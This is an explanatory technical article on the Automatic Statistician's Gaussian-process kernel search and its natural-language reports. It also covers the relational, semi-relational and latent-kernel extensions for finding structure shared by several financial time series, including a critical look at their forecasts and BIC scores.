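# The KAIST Explainable AI Center's research on the Automatic Statistician and on explaining time series

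## How the Automatic Statistician turns a time series into a written report

The Automatic Statistician is a group of computer programs that fit a statistical model to a data set and then describe the model in plain English. Some of these programs handle time series, which are measurements ordered in time, such as daily share prices. In the mid-2010s, Yunseong Hwang, Anh Tong and Jaesik Choi, then at the Ulsan National Institute of Science and Technology (UNIST) in South Korea, set out to extend the time series programs from one series to several, so that a report could describe what the series have in common.

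The UNIST group took most of its methods from two earlier papers. *Structure Discovery in Nonparametric Regression through Compositional Kernel Search* (Duvenaud, Lloyd and colleagues, 2013) introduced the search for a model. *Automatic Construction and Natural-Language Description of Nonparametric Regression Models* (Lloyd, Duvenaud and colleagues, 2014) expanded the range of models and added the English text. The 2014 system is called Automatic Bayesian Covariance Discovery (ABCD). The UNIST group calls its own search procedure, when run on one series at a time, compositional kernel learning (CKL).

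### Gaussian processes and kernels

ABCD treats a series as a noisy record of an unknown curve $f$ and places a probability distribution over curves. The distribution is a Gaussian process (GP): for any finite set of times, the heights of the curve at those times follow a joint Gaussian distribution. A mean function and a kernel fix the whole process. ABCD sets the mean to zero, which costs nothing because the kernel can absorb an unknown mean, so all the assumptions about the curve sit in the kernel,

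$$k(x,x') = \mathrm{Cov}(f(x), f(x')),$$

a function that gives how strongly the heights at two times vary together. If $k$ is high for times a week apart and low for times a year apart, the curve is smooth from week to week but free to wander over a year. If $k$ rises again at twelve months and at twenty-four, the curve has an annual cycle.

With a kernel in hand, forecasting is matrix algebra. Let $K$ hold the kernel's value for every pair of observed times, $\mathbf{y}$ the observed values and $\sigma_n^2$ the variance of the noise. Boettner (2025), in *gallifrey*, a software package that brings these methods to astronomy, gives the expected height at a new time $x^*$ as

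$$\mu(x^*) = K(x^*,\mathbf{x})\,[K + \sigma_n^2 I]^{-1}\,\mathbf{y}.$$

Each forecast is thus a weighted sum of the observed values, and the kernel and the noise level set the weights.

ABCD builds its kernels from five base kernels. Tong and Choi (2019), in *Discovering Latent Covariance Structures for Multiple Time Series*, list them in an appendix, following Lloyd and colleagues:

| Base kernel | Formula for $k(x,x')$ | Curves it encodes |
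|---|---|---|
| White noise (WN) | $\sigma^2\,\delta_{x,x'}$ | uncorrelated noise |
| Constant (C) | $\sigma^2$ | flat lines |
| Linear (LIN) | $\sigma^2 (x-\ell)(x'-\ell)$ | straight lines |
| Squared exponential (SE) | $\sigma^2 \exp\left(-\frac{(x-x')^2}{2\ell^2}\right)$ | smooth curves |
| Periodic (PER) | $\sigma^2\,\frac{\exp\left(\cos(2\pi(x-x')/p)/\ell^2\right) - I_0(1/\ell^2)}{\exp(1/\ell^2) - I_0(1/\ell^2)}$ | repeating curves |

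Here $\sigma^2$ sets the vertical scale, and $\delta_{x,x'}$ is 1 when the two times coincide and 0 otherwise. In SE, $\ell$ is the lengthscale, roughly how far apart two times must be before the function's values at those times stop being related. In LIN, $\ell$ is the time at which the line crosses zero. PER has a period $p$, and $I_0$ is a Bessel function used only to subtract a constant.

That subtraction keeps the report's descriptions simple. If PER and LIN still contained constants, their product would be $(\mathrm{PER}+\mathrm{C})\times(\mathrm{LIN}+\mathrm{C})$, which multiplies out into four unlike terms and would need four descriptions instead of one. For a similar reason, Lloyd and colleagues dropped the rational quadratic kernel used in the 2013 system, because it could capture a long trend and a short-term wobble in a single component, and no simple phrase describes both.

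Base kernels combine in a few ways. Adding two kernels adds two independent curves, so LIN + SE is a straight trend with smooth wandering around it. Duvenaud and colleagues compare addition to a logical OR, since two times count as similar if either kernel has a high value there, and multiplication to an AND. Multiplying PER by SE keeps the cycle but lets the similarity between distant cycles fade, so the shape of the cycle drifts. Multiplying by LIN makes the swings grow or shrink in proportion to time. (The product of two independent zero-mean GP curves has covariance $k_1 \times k_2$, but it is not itself a GP. The model is the GP that has this covariance.)

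A change point switches from one kernel to another around a date $\ell$:

$$k_{\mathrm{CP}} = w(x)\,w(x')\,k_1 + [1-w(x)]\,[1-w(x')]\,k_2,$$

where the weight is $w(x) = \tfrac12\left(1+\tanh\frac{\ell-x}{s}\right)$. This S-shaped function is close to 1 well before $\ell$ and close to 0 well after it, so $k_1$ governs the early part of the curve and $k_2$ the late part, while $s$ sets how gradual the handover is. A change window (CW) replaces $w(x)$ with a product of two such functions, and one kernel then applies inside a stretch of time and another outside it. The 2013 system had neither operation. On annual solar data from 1610 to 2011 it had no compact way to express the flat stretch from 1645 to 1715, when sunspots almost vanished.

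### The search for a kernel

The number of possible combinations is infinite, so ABCD explores them greedily:

1. Start from WN, the assumption that the series is pure noise.
2. Expand the current kernel with a grammar, a set of rewriting rules. If $S$ is any part of the kernel and $B$ any base kernel, the rules include $S \to S + B$, $S \to S \times B$, $S \to \mathrm{CP}(S,S)$ and $S \to \mathrm{CW}(S,S)$. Others swap one base kernel for another or delete a part. From WN the candidates include WN + SE and WN + LIN.
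3. Fit the parameters of every candidate by conjugate gradients, a standard hill-climbing method, with several random starting values for the new ones.
4. Score every candidate by the Bayesian information criterion (BIC).
5. Keep the candidate with the lowest score and go back to step 2, up to a preset depth. If WN + SE won the first round, WN + SE × LIN is among the candidates in the next.

The score for a model $M$ on data $D$ is

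$$\mathrm{BIC}(M) = -2\log p(D \mid M) + |M|\log|D|,$$

where $|M|$ is the number of parameters and $|D|$ the number of data points. The likelihood $p(D \mid M)$ already contains some protection against excess flexibility. Its logarithm is

$$-\tfrac12\,\mathbf{y}^\top (K+\sigma_n^2 I)^{-1}\mathbf{y} \;-\; \tfrac12\log|K+\sigma_n^2 I| \;-\; \tfrac{n}{2}\log 2\pi,$$

with $n$ for the number of data points. The first term rewards fit, and the second penalizes kernels that spread their probability over too many different curves. BIC then adds a flat price per parameter.

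Hwang, Tong and Choi (2015), of the UNIST group, report in *The Automatic Statistician* that for 129 daily closing prices of General Electric shares in 2001, CKL selected a kernel with seven parameters and a negative log-likelihood of 116.36. Since $\log 129 \approx 4.86$, the BIC is $2 \times 116.36 + 7 \times 4.86$, or about 266.7. An eighth parameter would have had to raise the log-likelihood by more than 2.43 to improve the BIC.

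Duvenaud and colleagues tested whether such a search finds structure that is really there. They drew 300 points from GPs with known kernels, added noise and ran the search. When the signal was ten times as strong as the noise, the search found all the relevant structure in all but one test. As the noise grew, it mostly chose simpler kernels. For example, it recovered LIN × PER when signal and noise were equally strong, but returned only SE when the noise was ten times stronger.

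### From kernel to English

The translation relies on two facts about GPs. A sum of kernels corresponds to a sum of curves, so the report can describe each term separately. Each factor in a product changes the curve in a consistent way, so each factor can have its own phrase.

ABCD therefore multiplies out all brackets until the kernel is a sum of products, and simplifies. SE × SE becomes a single SE with a new lengthscale, WN times C, SE or PER is still WN, and multiplying by C only rescales. In each remaining product, one kernel becomes the noun and the others become modifiers:

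| Kernel | As the noun | As a modifier |
|---|---|---|
| PER | periodic function | modulated by a periodic function |
| SE | smooth function | whose shape changes smoothly |
| WN | uncorrelated noise | – |
| C | constant | – |
| LIN | linear function | with linearly varying amplitude |
| change point | – | which applies until (or from) a date |

PER is the noun whenever it is present. Otherwise, the noun is WN, SE or C if one of them is present, and then LIN. Lloyd and colleagues used their own judgment to choose this order and some refinements of the wording. One refinement turns SE into the adverb "approximately" when it multiplies PER. Others insert fitted values, such as the period, or use the data to determine whether a line goes up or down.

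For example, the kernel SE × PER + LIN might be fitted to monthly data with a yearly cycle and a rising trend. It is already a sum of products, so the report has two components. In SE × PER, the noun is "periodic function" and SE adds the modifier "approximately", which gives "an approximately periodic function with a period of 1.0 years". LIN on its own becomes "a linearly increasing function". The text would be different for SE × (PER + LIN), which multiplies out to SE × PER + SE × LIN. In the second product, SE takes precedence over LIN for the noun, so the trend becomes "a smooth function with linearly varying amplitude".

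For example, ABCD found LIN + SE × PER × LIN + SE + WN × LIN for the monthly count of international airline passengers. The report describes four components: a linear increase, an approximately yearly cycle whose amplitude grows linearly, a smooth function, and noise whose spread also grows. At each step, the report adds the component that most reduces the error on held-out data. The linear trend accounts for 85.4% of the variation, the cycle brings the total to 98.5%, and the smooth function brings it to 99.8%. The average held-out error falls from 280.3 to 34.0, 12.4 and 9.1 with the first three components, and the fourth leaves it unchanged. Each component also gets its own section with plots, and a full report runs to 10–15 pages, according to *Scaling up the Automatic Statistician* (Kim and Teh, 2017).

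With change windows available, the system's description of the solar data includes a constant that applies from 1643 until 1716, almost exactly the quiet period that the 2013 system could not express. Another component is an approximately periodic function with a period of 10.8 years, which does not apply during those years. The UNIST group wanted descriptions like these, which identify an event and its dates, for share prices.

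### Describing a model and explaining it afterwards

Most explanations of machine-learning models are post-hoc: a separate method produces them once the model is finished, for example by ranking the inputs that mattered for one output. Because this method has no control over the model, faithful explanations are very hard to achieve, as *Interpretability Needs a New Paradigm* (2024) points out. *Scaling Inherently Interpretable Language Models* (2026) attributes this difficulty to training, which optimizes for prediction without tying readable variables to the output. A post-hoc method can still produce a faithful explanation, but this is not guaranteed and is hard to verify. Faithfulness here means how accurately an explanation reflects the model's behavior on a particular input, and *Navigating Disagreement Among Criteria for Evaluating Explanation Faithfulness* (2026) notes that existing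 measures can rank the same two explanations in opposite orders. For time series, *The Failures of Marginal Influence-Based Attribution Methods for Global Time Series Explanations* (2026) argues that conventional importance scores cannot give a faithful account of a model as a whole.

ABCD uses a phrase table to translate the kernel that produces its forecasts into English, so it needs no separate explanation method that could misrepresent the model. A reader with the table can recover most of the kernel expression from the text, for example PER × LIN from "periodic function with linearly varying amplitude". Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, warn that "inherently interpretable" is only a claim until somebody verifies it. They cite attention mechanisms in neural networks, which were considered inherently interpretable until later work cast doubt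 on this. ABCD's claim is easier to verify than most because the translation is mechanical, but the translation loses detail. Unless the report also prints the lengthscale, "approximately periodic" could describe a cycle that keeps its shape for fifty years or one that is unrecognizable after three. A description of the kernel also doesn't identify which past observations raised next month's forecast. A ranking of inputs comes closer to doing that.

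### Where the descriptions go wrong

The report describes the fitted model, so its accuracy about the data depends on how well the model fits. In one of Duvenaud and colleagues' synthetic tests, the true kernel was a sum of two smooth kernels with no cycle, but at equal levels of signal and noise the search returned SE × PER. ABCD's phrase rules would wrongly describe the data as "an approximately periodic function".

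The greedy search can also introduce errors. It keeps only one candidate at each round, so it can miss a better kernel that would have been built from a discarded one. The parameter fitting can also settle on a multiple of the true period, in which case the report would describe a yearly cycle as a two-year one. Boettner also lists instability, and overfitting when data are sparse. Perhaps more important for a reader, the report describes the winning kernel without showing how close the other kernels scored. On the solar data, Kim and Teh found that the second-best kernel had a BIC very close to the winner's, and a different kernel generally produces a different text.

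Later work has tried to address this. Saad, Patton and colleagues (2023), in *Sequential Monte Carlo Learning for Time Series Structure Discovery*, keep a weighted collection of kernels instead of one and use it to compute the probability that a series has a periodic component. On many data sets, their method also reaches a given forecasting accuracy 10 to 100 times faster than the greedy search. *Probabilistic Seasonality* (2026) likewise puts a prior distribution over kernel structures for economic series. Greedy composition scored by BIC is still used as a baseline, for instance in *Automated Kernel Discovery Towards Understanding High-dimensional Bayesian Optimization* (2026).

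The original system, ABCD, could only handle small data sets because the time to compute the likelihood grows with the cube of the number of data points. Kim and Teh reduced this to the square, so they could analyze medium-sized series of tens of thousands of points.

ABCD can report only what its base kernels and operations can express. Before it had change windows, for example, it could not express the flat stretch in the solar data. Li, Fox and Goodman (2024), in *Automated Statistical Model Discovery with Language Models*, avoid this restriction by having a language model propose and criticize statistical models written as programs, with no fixed list of parts. But richer kernels can be harder to read. Lloyd and colleagues noticed that their search favored kernels with nested brackets, which multiply out into long lists of components, so they built a second version that penalizes such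 kernels. This more readable version was somewhat less accurate overall. On the airline data, its error in forecasting the last tenth of the series was 2.10 times that of the best method, compared with 1.14 times for the unrestricted version.

The UNIST group addressed a different weakness, a shortage of evidence. Hwang, Tong and Choi (2016) write in *Automatic Construction of Nonparametric Relational Regression Models for Multiple Time Series* that a kernel learned from a single series is often too uninformative to yield a distinctive description. Their example is the fall in General Electric's share price after the attacks of September 11, 2001. CKL absorbed the fall into a rapidly varying SE component instead of isolating it, so a report would describe a smooth function that changes quickly, without mentioning the event.

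This is unsurprising given how BIC penalizes extra parameters. A change window for the fall needs at least two dates and a variance. With 129 data points, those three parameters add a penalty of about 14.6 points, which the improved fit to a few weeks of one company's prices must outweigh. If eight other companies fell in the same weeks, the case for a window is much stronger, but a program that analyzes one series at a time cannot use that evidence. The group made the same point about financial data in its reply to the reviewers at ICML, the machine-learning conference that published the 2016 paper. Its remedy was to fit a shared kernel to several series at once, either alone (relational kernel learning, RKL) or with an extra kernel for each series (semi-relational kernel learning, SRKL).

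## The 2016 method for finding a pattern shared by several time series

RKL keeps ABCD's search but fits each candidate kernel to a whole group of series. Hwang and colleagues give all the series in the group the same compositional kernel $k$, with the same periods, lengthscales and dates. Series $j$ gets two numbers of its own, and its kernel is

$$k_j(x,x') = b_j^2 + v_j^2\,k(x,x').$$

The constant $b_j^2$ lets the series sit at its own level, and $v_j^2$ stretches or shrinks its movements, so a $400 share and a $30 share can have the same kernel. For each candidate, the program adds up the log-likelihoods of the $J$ series,

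$$\log p(D \mid M) = \sum_{j=1}^{J} \log p(d_j \mid M),$$

and BIC picks the winner as before, with $|D|$ now counting the data points of all the series together.

This sum eases the shortage of evidence. For a single stock, a change window has to raise the log-likelihood by about 7.3 to offset the BIC penalty for its three parameters. For nine stocks, the same three parameters add $3 \times \ln 1161 \approx 21.2$ BIC points, so the window has to raise the total log-likelihood by about 10.6, or about 1.2 per stock.

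The group tried the method on three sets of financial series, each containing a well-known disturbance:

- daily share prices of General Electric, Microsoft, Exxon Mobil, Pfizer, Citigroup, Walmart, Intel, BP and AIG from May to December 2001, with 129 prices each
- monthly house price indexes for New York, Los Angeles, Chicago, Phoenix, San Diego and San Francisco from 2004 to 2013, a period that includes the subprime mortgage crisis
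- 132 exchange rates against the US dollar for each of the South African rand, Indonesian rupiah, Malaysian ringgit and Russian rouble, from 28 June to 30 December 2015

RKL worked as the group had hoped on the stocks of Exxon Mobil, General Electric and Microsoft. Given all three together, it put a constant kernel inside a change window around the fall and recovery after September 11, as Hwang and colleagues show in a plot of the components. This made the event a separate component with its own dates, which a report can describe in a sentence.

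A small synthetic test supports the idea of pooling. The group drew 20 data sets from a single known kernel and re-estimated its parameters from one data set, then two, and so on up to all 20. The parameter error fell as the number of data sets grew. But the optimizer started from the true values, which makes the task easier than it would be in practice. The 20 data sets were also independent draws, unlike share prices in the same market.

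### A shared kernel is not a correlation

Time series that share a kernel need not move together. Two curves drawn from the same SE kernel are equally smooth, but one can rise while the other falls. In RKL the series are independent once the kernel is fixed, so the covariance between General Electric's curve and Microsoft's is zero at every pair of dates. Microsoft's forecast is a weighted sum of its own past prices, and the other companies' prices affect it only through the choice of the kernel and its parameters.

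Bonilla, Chai and Williams, in *Multi-task Gaussian Process Prediction*, contrast an older family of models with this property with one that does learn correlations. In their model, the covariance between series $l$ at time $x$ and series $m$ at time $x'$ is

$$\mathrm{Cov}(f_l(x), f_m(x')) = K^f_{lm}\,k(x,x'),$$

where the program learns the matrix $K^f$ from the data. A negative entry means that two series tend to move in opposite directions, and observations of one can change the forecast of the other. (Even here, as Bonilla and colleagues prove, this transfer cancels out if the data are free of noise and all series have observations at the same times.) RKL has no such matrix.

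RKL found that the three stocks behaved unusually between the same dates. The fall in all three is visible in the data, but its direction had no effect on the choice of kernel. The observed values enter the likelihood only through a quadratic term, which stays the same if every value changes sign. If Exxon Mobil's prices were turned upside down, so that the shares jumped after the attacks, RKL would give every kernel the same score and choose the same one.

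The group's own descriptions go further than this. In the abstract of the 2016 paper, the group claims to find "common, shared causes of changes", and Tong (2021), in *Probabilistic Model Discovery Relational Learning and Scalable Inference*, says that RKL assumes all the series are "globally correlated". Correlation may be a good reason to group certain series, but the likelihood measures neither correlation nor causation. The link to September 11 came from people who knew what had happened on that date.

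The independence assumption also affects how much evidence the program counts. If it received nine identical copies of General Electric's prices, the copies would add no new information, but the summed log-likelihood would be nine times as large, and each copy would need to contribute only 1.2 towards a change window instead of 7.3. Real stocks fall somewhere between nine copies and nine independent series, so for stocks that move together, RKL will tend to overstate the evidence for the structure it finds.

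### Adding a kernel for each series

RKL has no room for anything peculiar to one company or city apart from its level and scale. SRKL adds a second kernel for each series:

$$K_j = K_S + K_{d_j}.$$

$K_S$ is the shared kernel and $K_{d_j}$ belongs to series $j$ alone. Ideally, both would be compositional kernels with English descriptions. The group ruled this out because of the size of the search. With $n$ candidates for each kernel, a joint search has to consider $n^{J+1}$ combinations, and even with only 20 candidates, nine stocks would give about ten trillion. (A cheaper scheme seems possible. With the shared kernel's parameters held fixed, the series are independent, so a program could search each one separately, with about $Jn^2 = 3600$ fits in this example. It would lose the joint tuning of the shared parameters.)

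Instead, SRKL uses a spectral mixture kernel for $K_{d_j}$. This is a sum of rhythms, here ten of them:

$$k_{\mathrm{SM}}(x,x') = \sum_{q=1}^{10} w_q \exp\left(-2\pi^2 s_q (x-x')^2\right)\cos\left(2\pi \mu_q (x-x')\right).$$

Each rhythm has a weight $w_q$, a frequency $\mu_q$ and a spread $s_q$, which controls how quickly the rhythm loses its shape. With enough rhythms, the sum can approximate almost any kernel that depends only on the gap between two times. For this part, the program only tunes 30 numbers per series and doesn't search over structures.

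The search has to keep this flexible part from explaining all of the data by itself. In each round, the program tunes the shared and separate kernels together, but it chooses the shared kernel by a BIC computed from $K_S$ alone. Early on, $K_S$ is crude and the spectral mixture fits what it misses. As $K_S$ improves, the spectral mixture has less left to fit. The group also saw the search go too far in one example, where from the third round on the likelihood under $K_S$ kept improving while the likelihood under the full kernel $K_j$ got worse.

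One of the three ICML reviewers objected that the spectral mixture damages the interpretability that was a key aspect of the original system. In its reply, the group agreed that such a kernel is hard to put into words, but argued that in the later rounds the shared kernel explains most of the data and the spectral mixture fits only the residuals. It gave no figure for how much of the variation is left undescribed. This omission matters because ABCD's reports do give such figures for their components. Three years later, Tong and Choi wrote more bluntly that the spectral mixture prevents users from deriving interpretable models.

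Another reviewer pointed out that the spectral mixture is technically a special case of ABCD's own grammar. Each rhythm is a smooth kernel times a periodic one, and a program could write a sentence about each. But a reader would get ten sentences about overlapping rhythms that the optimizer picked for their joint fit, and there is no reason to expect any one rhythm to correspond to something real.

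### Forecasts

The group formed seven settings by taking the two to nine largest series from each data set. It then compared forecasts for the period after the training data, which was 14 days for stocks, 13 months for house prices and 13 days for currencies. The table gives the root mean square error (RMSE), the typical size of a forecast error.

| Setting | CKL | RKL | SRKL |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 stocks | 0.40 | 0.78 | 0.38 |
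| 6 stocks | 3.69 | 5.75 | 1.22 |
| 9 stocks | 8.35 | 9.77 | 4.85 |
| 2 cities | 6.58 | 2.75 | 3.12 |
| 4 cities | 5.84 | 3.66 | 2.22 |
| 6 cities | 7.96 | 5.33 | 3.10 |
| 4 currencies | 330.00 | 282.24 | 201.56 |

SRKL has the lowest error in six of the seven settings. RKL has a lower error than CKL on house prices and currencies but a higher one on all three sets of stocks, even though its best description was of stocks. RKL can describe stocks well and still forecast them less accurately, because a component confined to the weeks after September 11 contributes nothing to a forecast for late December. Forcing nine companies to share every lengthscale can also make the forecast worse.

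On nine stocks, RKL's error is twice that of SRKL, but the report describes the more accurate model less completely. RKL's shared kernel has a full English description, while SRKL's forecasts depend partly on a spectral mixture kernel that the report cannot describe. The spectral mixture may not account for the whole gap in error, because the two searches can settle on different shared kernels.

The results are less solid than seven settings suggest, because the settings use only three data sets, with smaller sets such as the three-stock set contained in larger ones. The currency figures almost entirely reflect the rupiah, which traded at around 14,000 to the dollar when the other three currencies were below 100. An ICML reviewer also complained that the group had used a single split into training and test data and gave no error bars, so nobody could tell whether the differences were significant.

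In reply, the group broke the results down by series. SRKL had a lower error than CKL on 16 of the 19 series, with an average reduction of 40.1%. If the series were independent, luck alone would produce 16 or more wins about once in 450 tries. But the nine stocks share one two-week test period, so a lucky guess about the market in those two weeks would improve many of the forecasts. Tong and Choi reran the method in 2019 under the name R-ABCD and added error bars. On the nine stocks, its error was 4.88 ± 0.03, against 8.37 ± 0.03 for ABCD. The bars come from five runs on the same split, so they show that the fitting is stable. It is still unknown whether the advantage would hold in another period.

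Another reviewer said the paper lacked a really standard baseline, such as a GP with a plain SE kernel. The group answered that the original Automatic Statistician had already beaten several established methods, but that doesn't show how those methods would do on these data. In the 2019 rerun, two models that do let series share curves had lower errors than R-ABCD on the currencies, though not on the stocks.

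### Checking the BIC scores

RKL's main success by the group's own yardstick is its BIC. For the six largest stocks, the paper's appendix gives enough detail to recompute the scores, with $6 \times 129 = 774$ data points and $\ln 774 \approx 6.65$:

| Method | Negative log-likelihood | Parameters | BIC, recomputed | BIC, as printed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CKL | 946.89 | 49 | 2219.7 | 2219.71 |
| RKL | 1007.09 | 18 | 2133.9 | 2066.18 |
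| SRKL | 988.15 | 204 | 3333.2 | 3333.21 |

RKL fits the data slightly worse than six separate kernels but needs far fewer parameters. Its printed BIC is about 68 points too low, but it still wins after the correction. The printed figure matches what the formula gives with a base-10 logarithm ($18 \times \log_{10} 774 \approx 52.0$), while the other two rows use the natural logarithm. Using a base-10 logarithm also reproduces RKL's printed BIC in all six stock and housing settings. With natural logarithms throughout, RKL still beats CKL in five of these and loses in the two-city setting, as it did in print. On the currencies, the printed scores favor CKL, but its penalty for four separate kernels is only 9.1 points, less than two parameters should add. That cannot be right, so the currency comparison is not usable.

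RKL's lead on the six stocks also depends on how heavily BIC penalizes CKL's parameters. The group used a penalty of $\ln 774$ for each parameter, although each helps to fit only one stock's 129 prices. The appendix lists a separate BIC for each stock that uses $\ln 129$ instead, and these six add up to 2131.9, almost the same as RKL's 2133.9. Using $\ln 129$ for RKL's per-stock scale factors as well would lower its BIC, probably enough to put it slightly ahead again. There is therefore some evidence that one kernel can replace six, but it is much weaker than the printed gap of 154 points suggests.

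SRKL has the worst BIC in every setting and the best forecasts in nearly all of them. Most of the BIC gap comes from the spectral mixtures, which add 180 parameters for six stocks. But SRKL also has a negative log-likelihood of 1249.82 for four cities, more than twice RKL's 586.81. Hwang and colleagues attribute such figures to the likelihood's penalty on complex kernels. That can't be the full explanation, because SRKL can reproduce any RKL model by setting the weights of the spectral mixtures to zero. The gap in likelihood suggests that the search or the optimizer did not find the best solution.

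### What a banker would learn

On the four currencies, SRKL chose the shared kernel CW(SE + CW(WN + SE, WN), C). The group considered this an important finding because the inner window marks the turbulence of autumn 2015, while ABCD, run on each currency separately, had found a change point only for the rupiah. The third ICML reviewer wanted to see some of the generated text and asked how the expression would translate for someone who works at a bank.

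The reply to ICML contains six lines of report text. The last column below shows where each line comes from in the expression. In this notation, the first kernel in a change window applies outside the window and the second applies inside it.

| Description | Dates in 2015 | Origin in the kernel |
|---|---|---|
| A smooth function | until 6 June, and from 16 July | first SE |
| A constant | 6 June to 16 July | C |
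| A smooth function | until 6 June, 16 July to 26 September, and from 9 October | second SE |
| Uncorrelated noise | as in the line above | first WN |
| Uncorrelated noise | 26 September to 9 October | second WN |
| A very smooth function | 26 September to 9 October | none |

The expression multiplies out into five terms, so the sixth line doesn't match any of them. That line would be correct if the inner window contained WN + SE instead of WN. Either the expression in the paper or the text in the reply must be wrong, even though the system's main attraction is that it translates expressions into text mechanically.

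The outer window opens on 6 June, but the data begin on 28 June, so three of the six lines refer to a stretch "until 6 June" for which there are no exchange rates. In effect, the outer window is a single change point on 16 July. The paper also places the inner window between mid-September and mid-October, starting roughly ten days earlier and ending a week later than in the reply.

A human editor might leave out the sixth line and shorten the rest to say that the shared component is flat until 16 July and then drifts smoothly with some daily noise, except that between 26 September and 9 October part of the drift stops and the noise changes. The banker would still not know whether the noise grew or shrank, since both lines just call it uncorrelated noise. The text also doesn't give a direction for any currency. The researchers themselves made the connection with US interest rate policy that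 the paper offers as an explanation. Each currency also has its own spectral mixture, so the rupiah may not have been flat even when the shared component was.

The group admitted that its reports might not get immediate attention from the financial industry, but expected such systems to become useful there by finding hidden changes automatically. Someone must first decide which series belong together, and the group had chosen series that plausibly responded to the same events. Nguyen and Raff (2019), in *Heterogeneous Relational Kernel Learning*, instead used 60 artificial series of six different kinds: ten each of sine waves, straight lines, sine waves with a trend, random noise, step functions, and sinc functions, which ripple outward from a central peak. RKL and SRKL both chose PER × SE + LIN for the entire collection, meaning a linear function plus a periodic function whose shape changes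 smoothly. That suits the ten sine waves with a trend, but Nguyen and Raff point out that it describes most of the other 50 series poorly. Neither method can leave a series out.

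## Later methods for partly shared patterns, event data and change points

In 2019, Tong and Choi removed this restriction with the latent kernel model (LKM). Each series gets its own selection from a common set of kernels, so a report can describe what all the series share, what only some share and what is unique to one. The LKM also omits SRKL's spectral mixtures, so every component has an English description.

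### A matrix of switches

The selection is a binary matrix $Z$ with a row for each series and a column for each kernel. If $z_{nk}=1$, series $n$ uses kernel $C_k$, and if $z_{nk}=0$, it does not. The curve behind series $n$ is then

$$f_n \sim \mathcal{GP}\left(0,\ \sum_{k=1}^{K} z_{nk}\,C_k\right),$$

and the observations are this curve plus noise with its own variance $\sigma_n^2$.

Tong and Choi's main example consists of 157 weekly values, from July 2015 to July 2018, of the gold price, the crude oil price, the NASDAQ share index and an index of the US dollar. They print three components from the report on these series, which correspond to this part of $Z$:

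| Series | Periodic, varying amplitude | Smooth | Linear |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Oil | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| NASDAQ | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Dollar index | 1 | 1 | 0 |

RKL corresponds to a matrix of ones, except that it also gives each series a scale factor. The LKM has no such factor, so series that share a kernel also share its amplitude. The model therefore suits series on a common scale.

Tong and Choi give $Z$ a prior distribution called the Indian buffet process, which makes the program less likely to switch on every kernel for every series. The name comes from imagining customers at a buffet with infinitely many dishes. The first customer takes a random number of dishes, $\alpha$ on average. Customer $n$ has probability $m/n$ of taking each dish that $m$ earlier customers chose, and also tries $\alpha/n$ new dishes on average. Here the customers are series and the dishes are kernels.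 The next series is likely to use a kernel that many earlier series use, and new kernels become rarer with each series. Four series together use $\alpha(1+\tfrac12+\tfrac13+\tfrac14) \approx 2.08\alpha$ kernels on average. Because the number in use stays finite, the likelihood is well defined even with infinitely many kernels available.

As in RKL, the series are independent given their kernels. Tong and Choi see this as an advantage over models in which series share actual curves, since two series can have the same kind of pattern and still look different. When they drew two sequences from one periodic GP and gave the program two periodic kernels to choose from, it assigned both sequences to the same kernel.

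### Learning which switches are on

For each entry of $Z$, the program learns a probability $\nu_{nk}$ that the switch is on. It uses variational inference, which adjusts these probabilities to approximate the true posterior distribution as closely as possible. This requires averaging the log-likelihood of each series over all settings of its switches. With $K$ kernels, each series has $2^K$ settings (1,024 for ten kernels and more than a million for twenty), and each setting needs its own matrix inverse and determinant.

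The program could average over a few random settings instead, but a switch that jumps between 0 and 1 gives gradient methods nothing to follow. The Gumbel-Softmax relaxation therefore replaces each switch with a dial that can take any value between 0 and 1:

$$\tilde z_{nk} = \frac{\exp\left(\frac{\log \nu_{nk} + g_1}{\lambda}\right)}{\exp\left(\frac{\log \nu_{nk} + g_1}{\lambda}\right) + \exp\left(\frac{\log(1-\nu_{nk}) + g_2}{\lambda}\right)}.$$

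Here $g_1$ and $g_2$ are random draws from a Gumbel distribution, and $\lambda$ is a temperature. The dial is above one half with probability $\nu_{nk}$, and a low temperature brings it closer to 0 or 1. The program draws several sets of dials, computes the likelihood for each set with the kernel $\sum_k \tilde z_{nk} C_k$, and averages the results. The number of matrix inversions per series now equals the number of draws, and the program can improve the probabilities by following the gradient.

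With the relaxation, the program fits blends in which a kernel may be 70% on, but the report describes a series as either having a component or lacking it. If the program rounds the probabilities, readers can't tell 0.6 from 0.99, because both produce the same sentence.

### Partial set expansion

The kernels come from a search that Tong and Choi call partial set expansion. The program keeps a set of kernels, each a product of base kernels, and improves it step by step:

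1. Replace one kernel in the set with its expansions under the grammar. If an expansion is a sum, add each term as a separate kernel.
2. Refit the kernel parameters and $Z$ for the whole set.
3. Keep the new set if BIC improves, and otherwise restore the old one.
4. Go on to the next kernel, down to a preset depth.

For example, the set {LIN, PER, SE} might become {LIN × SE, PER × SE, SE}. A series with all three switches on then has the kernel (LIN + PER) × SE + SE.

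In SRKL, finding a separate compositional kernel for each series would have required an impossibly large search. The LKM instead searches for one common set of kernels and uses $Z$ to assign them to the series. Tong and Choi calculate that this covers far more structures than CKL does, but they concede that it may miss the best one because the fitting of $Z$ can stop at a local optimum. The search also accepts the first expansion that improves BIC, so the result can depend on the order in which the program tries expansions.

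The grammar in the paper's appendix has rules for adding and multiplying kernels, but none for change points or change windows. Without them, the program could not isolate an event and give its dates, which RKL did for the fall in share prices after September 11.

### From switches to sentences

Each column of $Z$ yields a sentence of the form "[series] share [description]". The switches supply the names of the series, and ABCD's phrases supply the description. For the three components in the table, the report tells the reader that:

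- gold, oil, NASDAQ and the dollar index share a periodic component with a period of 1.4 years, an amplitude that grows linearly in both directions from April 2017, and a lengthscale of 4.9 days within each period
- gold, oil and the dollar index share a smooth function with a lengthscale of 2.7 weeks
- NASDAQ has a linear function.

The periodic component is doubtful. Three years of data cover only slightly more than two periods of 1.4 years, which is little evidence for a cycle in four markets. The lengthscale of 4.9 days is also shorter than the week between observations, so the component can change a lot from one value to the next, as long as it roughly repeats 1.4 years later. The sentence describing it is nevertheless worded as confidently as the other two.

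The program can also write a report on each pair of series, which makes six reports for these four series and 36 for nine stocks. A pairwise report lists the components that both series have, followed by those that only one has. It also plots each component separately for each series. The plotted curve for component $k$ in series $n$ is

$$C_k\Big(\sum_{j} z_{nj}C_j + \sigma_n^2 I\Big)^{-1}\mathbf{x}_n,$$

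where $\mathbf{x}_n$ holds the observed values, so a shared component can have a different curve in each series. Gold and oil turned out to have many components in common, while NASDAQ and the dollar index had many that differed.

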